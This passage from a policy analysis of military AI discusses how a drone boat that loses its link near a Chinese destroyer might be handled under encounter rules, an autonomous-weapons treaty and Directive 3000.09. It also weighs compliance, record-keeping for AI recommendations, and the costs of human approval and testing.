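Her proposal for record-keeping is safer. It would attach the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence to every AI recommendation, so that investigators could reconstruct how a mistake happened. Such records might have shown how old the data on the Minab school was and whether Maven displayed that age to the people who approved the strike.

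### When a boat loses its link

Suppose an American drone boat loses its radio link while heading at 20 knots towards a stationary Chinese destroyer five nautical miles away. If the boat holds its course and speed, it will reach the destroyer in 15 minutes.

Under Shugart's encounter rules, the boat would show agreed lights and broadcast its position, the Americans would tell the Chinese that they had lost control of it, and the Chinese would avoid jamming it. The collision regulations already have a signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly, but it might not fit a boat whose software still steers well without its operator. The captain would also have to decide whether to believe the American message.

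A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply if the boat was unarmed. If it was armed, the treaty might forbid it to choose targets by itself or limit where it could attack. The captain could not check in 15 minutes whether the boat's software complied with the treaty.

Directive 3000.09 also excludes unarmed boats. An armed boat that could not carry out an attack as its commander intended would have to break it off or get new instructions from its operator. Testers should have tried the boat under jamming before the Navy fielded it. But if its weapons were only for defending the boat under an operator's supervision, the Navy could have skipped the senior review, and no operator could intervene while the link was down.

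| Approach | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter rules | Lights, a broadcast position, a warning from the owner and no jamming | Whether the warning is true and whether the boat carries hidden explosives |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Possibly limits on what an armed boat may attack without a person | How an unarmed boat behaves and how the captain can check an armed one |
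| Directive 3000.09 | Tests and a safe response to failure, for armed boats only | What the Chinese captain knows about any of this |

The approaches would work better together. The US Navy could program its boats to slow to 5 knots and turn away from nearby ships whenever they lost their link, test this under jamming, and announce it publicly. The destroyer's crew could then check the boat's behaviour on radar without knowing anything about its software. If the boat slowed but failed to turn, it would take an hour to reach the destroyer instead of 15 minutes, which would give both governments more time to talk.

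This rule would have drawbacks too. A slow boat is easy to capture, and an attacker could imitate a harmless failure to get closer. If a boat's fallback software also failed, the boat would look more threatening than it would today, because the captain would expect any harmless boat to slow down.

### Would rivals keep to the rules?

Plenty of evidence shows that states break such agreements. CNAS says that Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones several times, violating the collision regulations, despite the 2014 memorandum. In a crisis, a broken rule could make things worse if the other side used it as a reason to escalate.

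Rules can help even when states only partly obey them. India and China had agreed to limit weapons and military build-ups along their disputed border. The agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the soldiers fought with fists and clubs, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thinks more might have died without them. Cooperation has since deteriorated, and some Indians now consider the agreements almost meaningless.

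Rules for drone boats would probably help most in ordinary times, when neither navy wants a fight and a captain mainly needs to know what an unfamiliar boat is doing. The rules could prevent some of the incidents that start a crisis, though not a deliberate attack, and they would be useful even if both sides later dropped them.

### What restraint costs

Some rules would hinder militaries more than others. A boat that broadcasts its position loses little on a routine voyage, but it can't secretly follow an enemy fleet. Shugart's provision for suspending the rules addresses this, though suspending them at the start of a crisis might itself look like preparation for war. A ban on jamming could hinder militaries more, because a captain who suspects that a boat is a bomb would lose a way of stopping it without gunfire.

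The biggest drawback of requiring a person to approve each attack is that the weapon becomes useless when the enemy cuts communications. CNAS expects both sides to abandon such limits in a large war. A government that kept them while its enemy did not could lose ships and crews. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the operator can't see or question the machine's evidence, so the requirement may greatly weaken a military while providing little protection.

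The main drawback of testing is that it takes time, but it can also speed up adoption. The Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy argues that people are more willing to use a system they trust. Without that trust they may delay, as the warship captain off Yemen did with an AI-based update.

The delay also depends on how rare a failure the testers want to rule out. In the earlier example, it took 15 days of trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and four years to rule out 1 in 10,000. An armed force in an urgent war may be unable to wait four years, but it would need a very good reason to field an armed drone boat without 15 days of trials.
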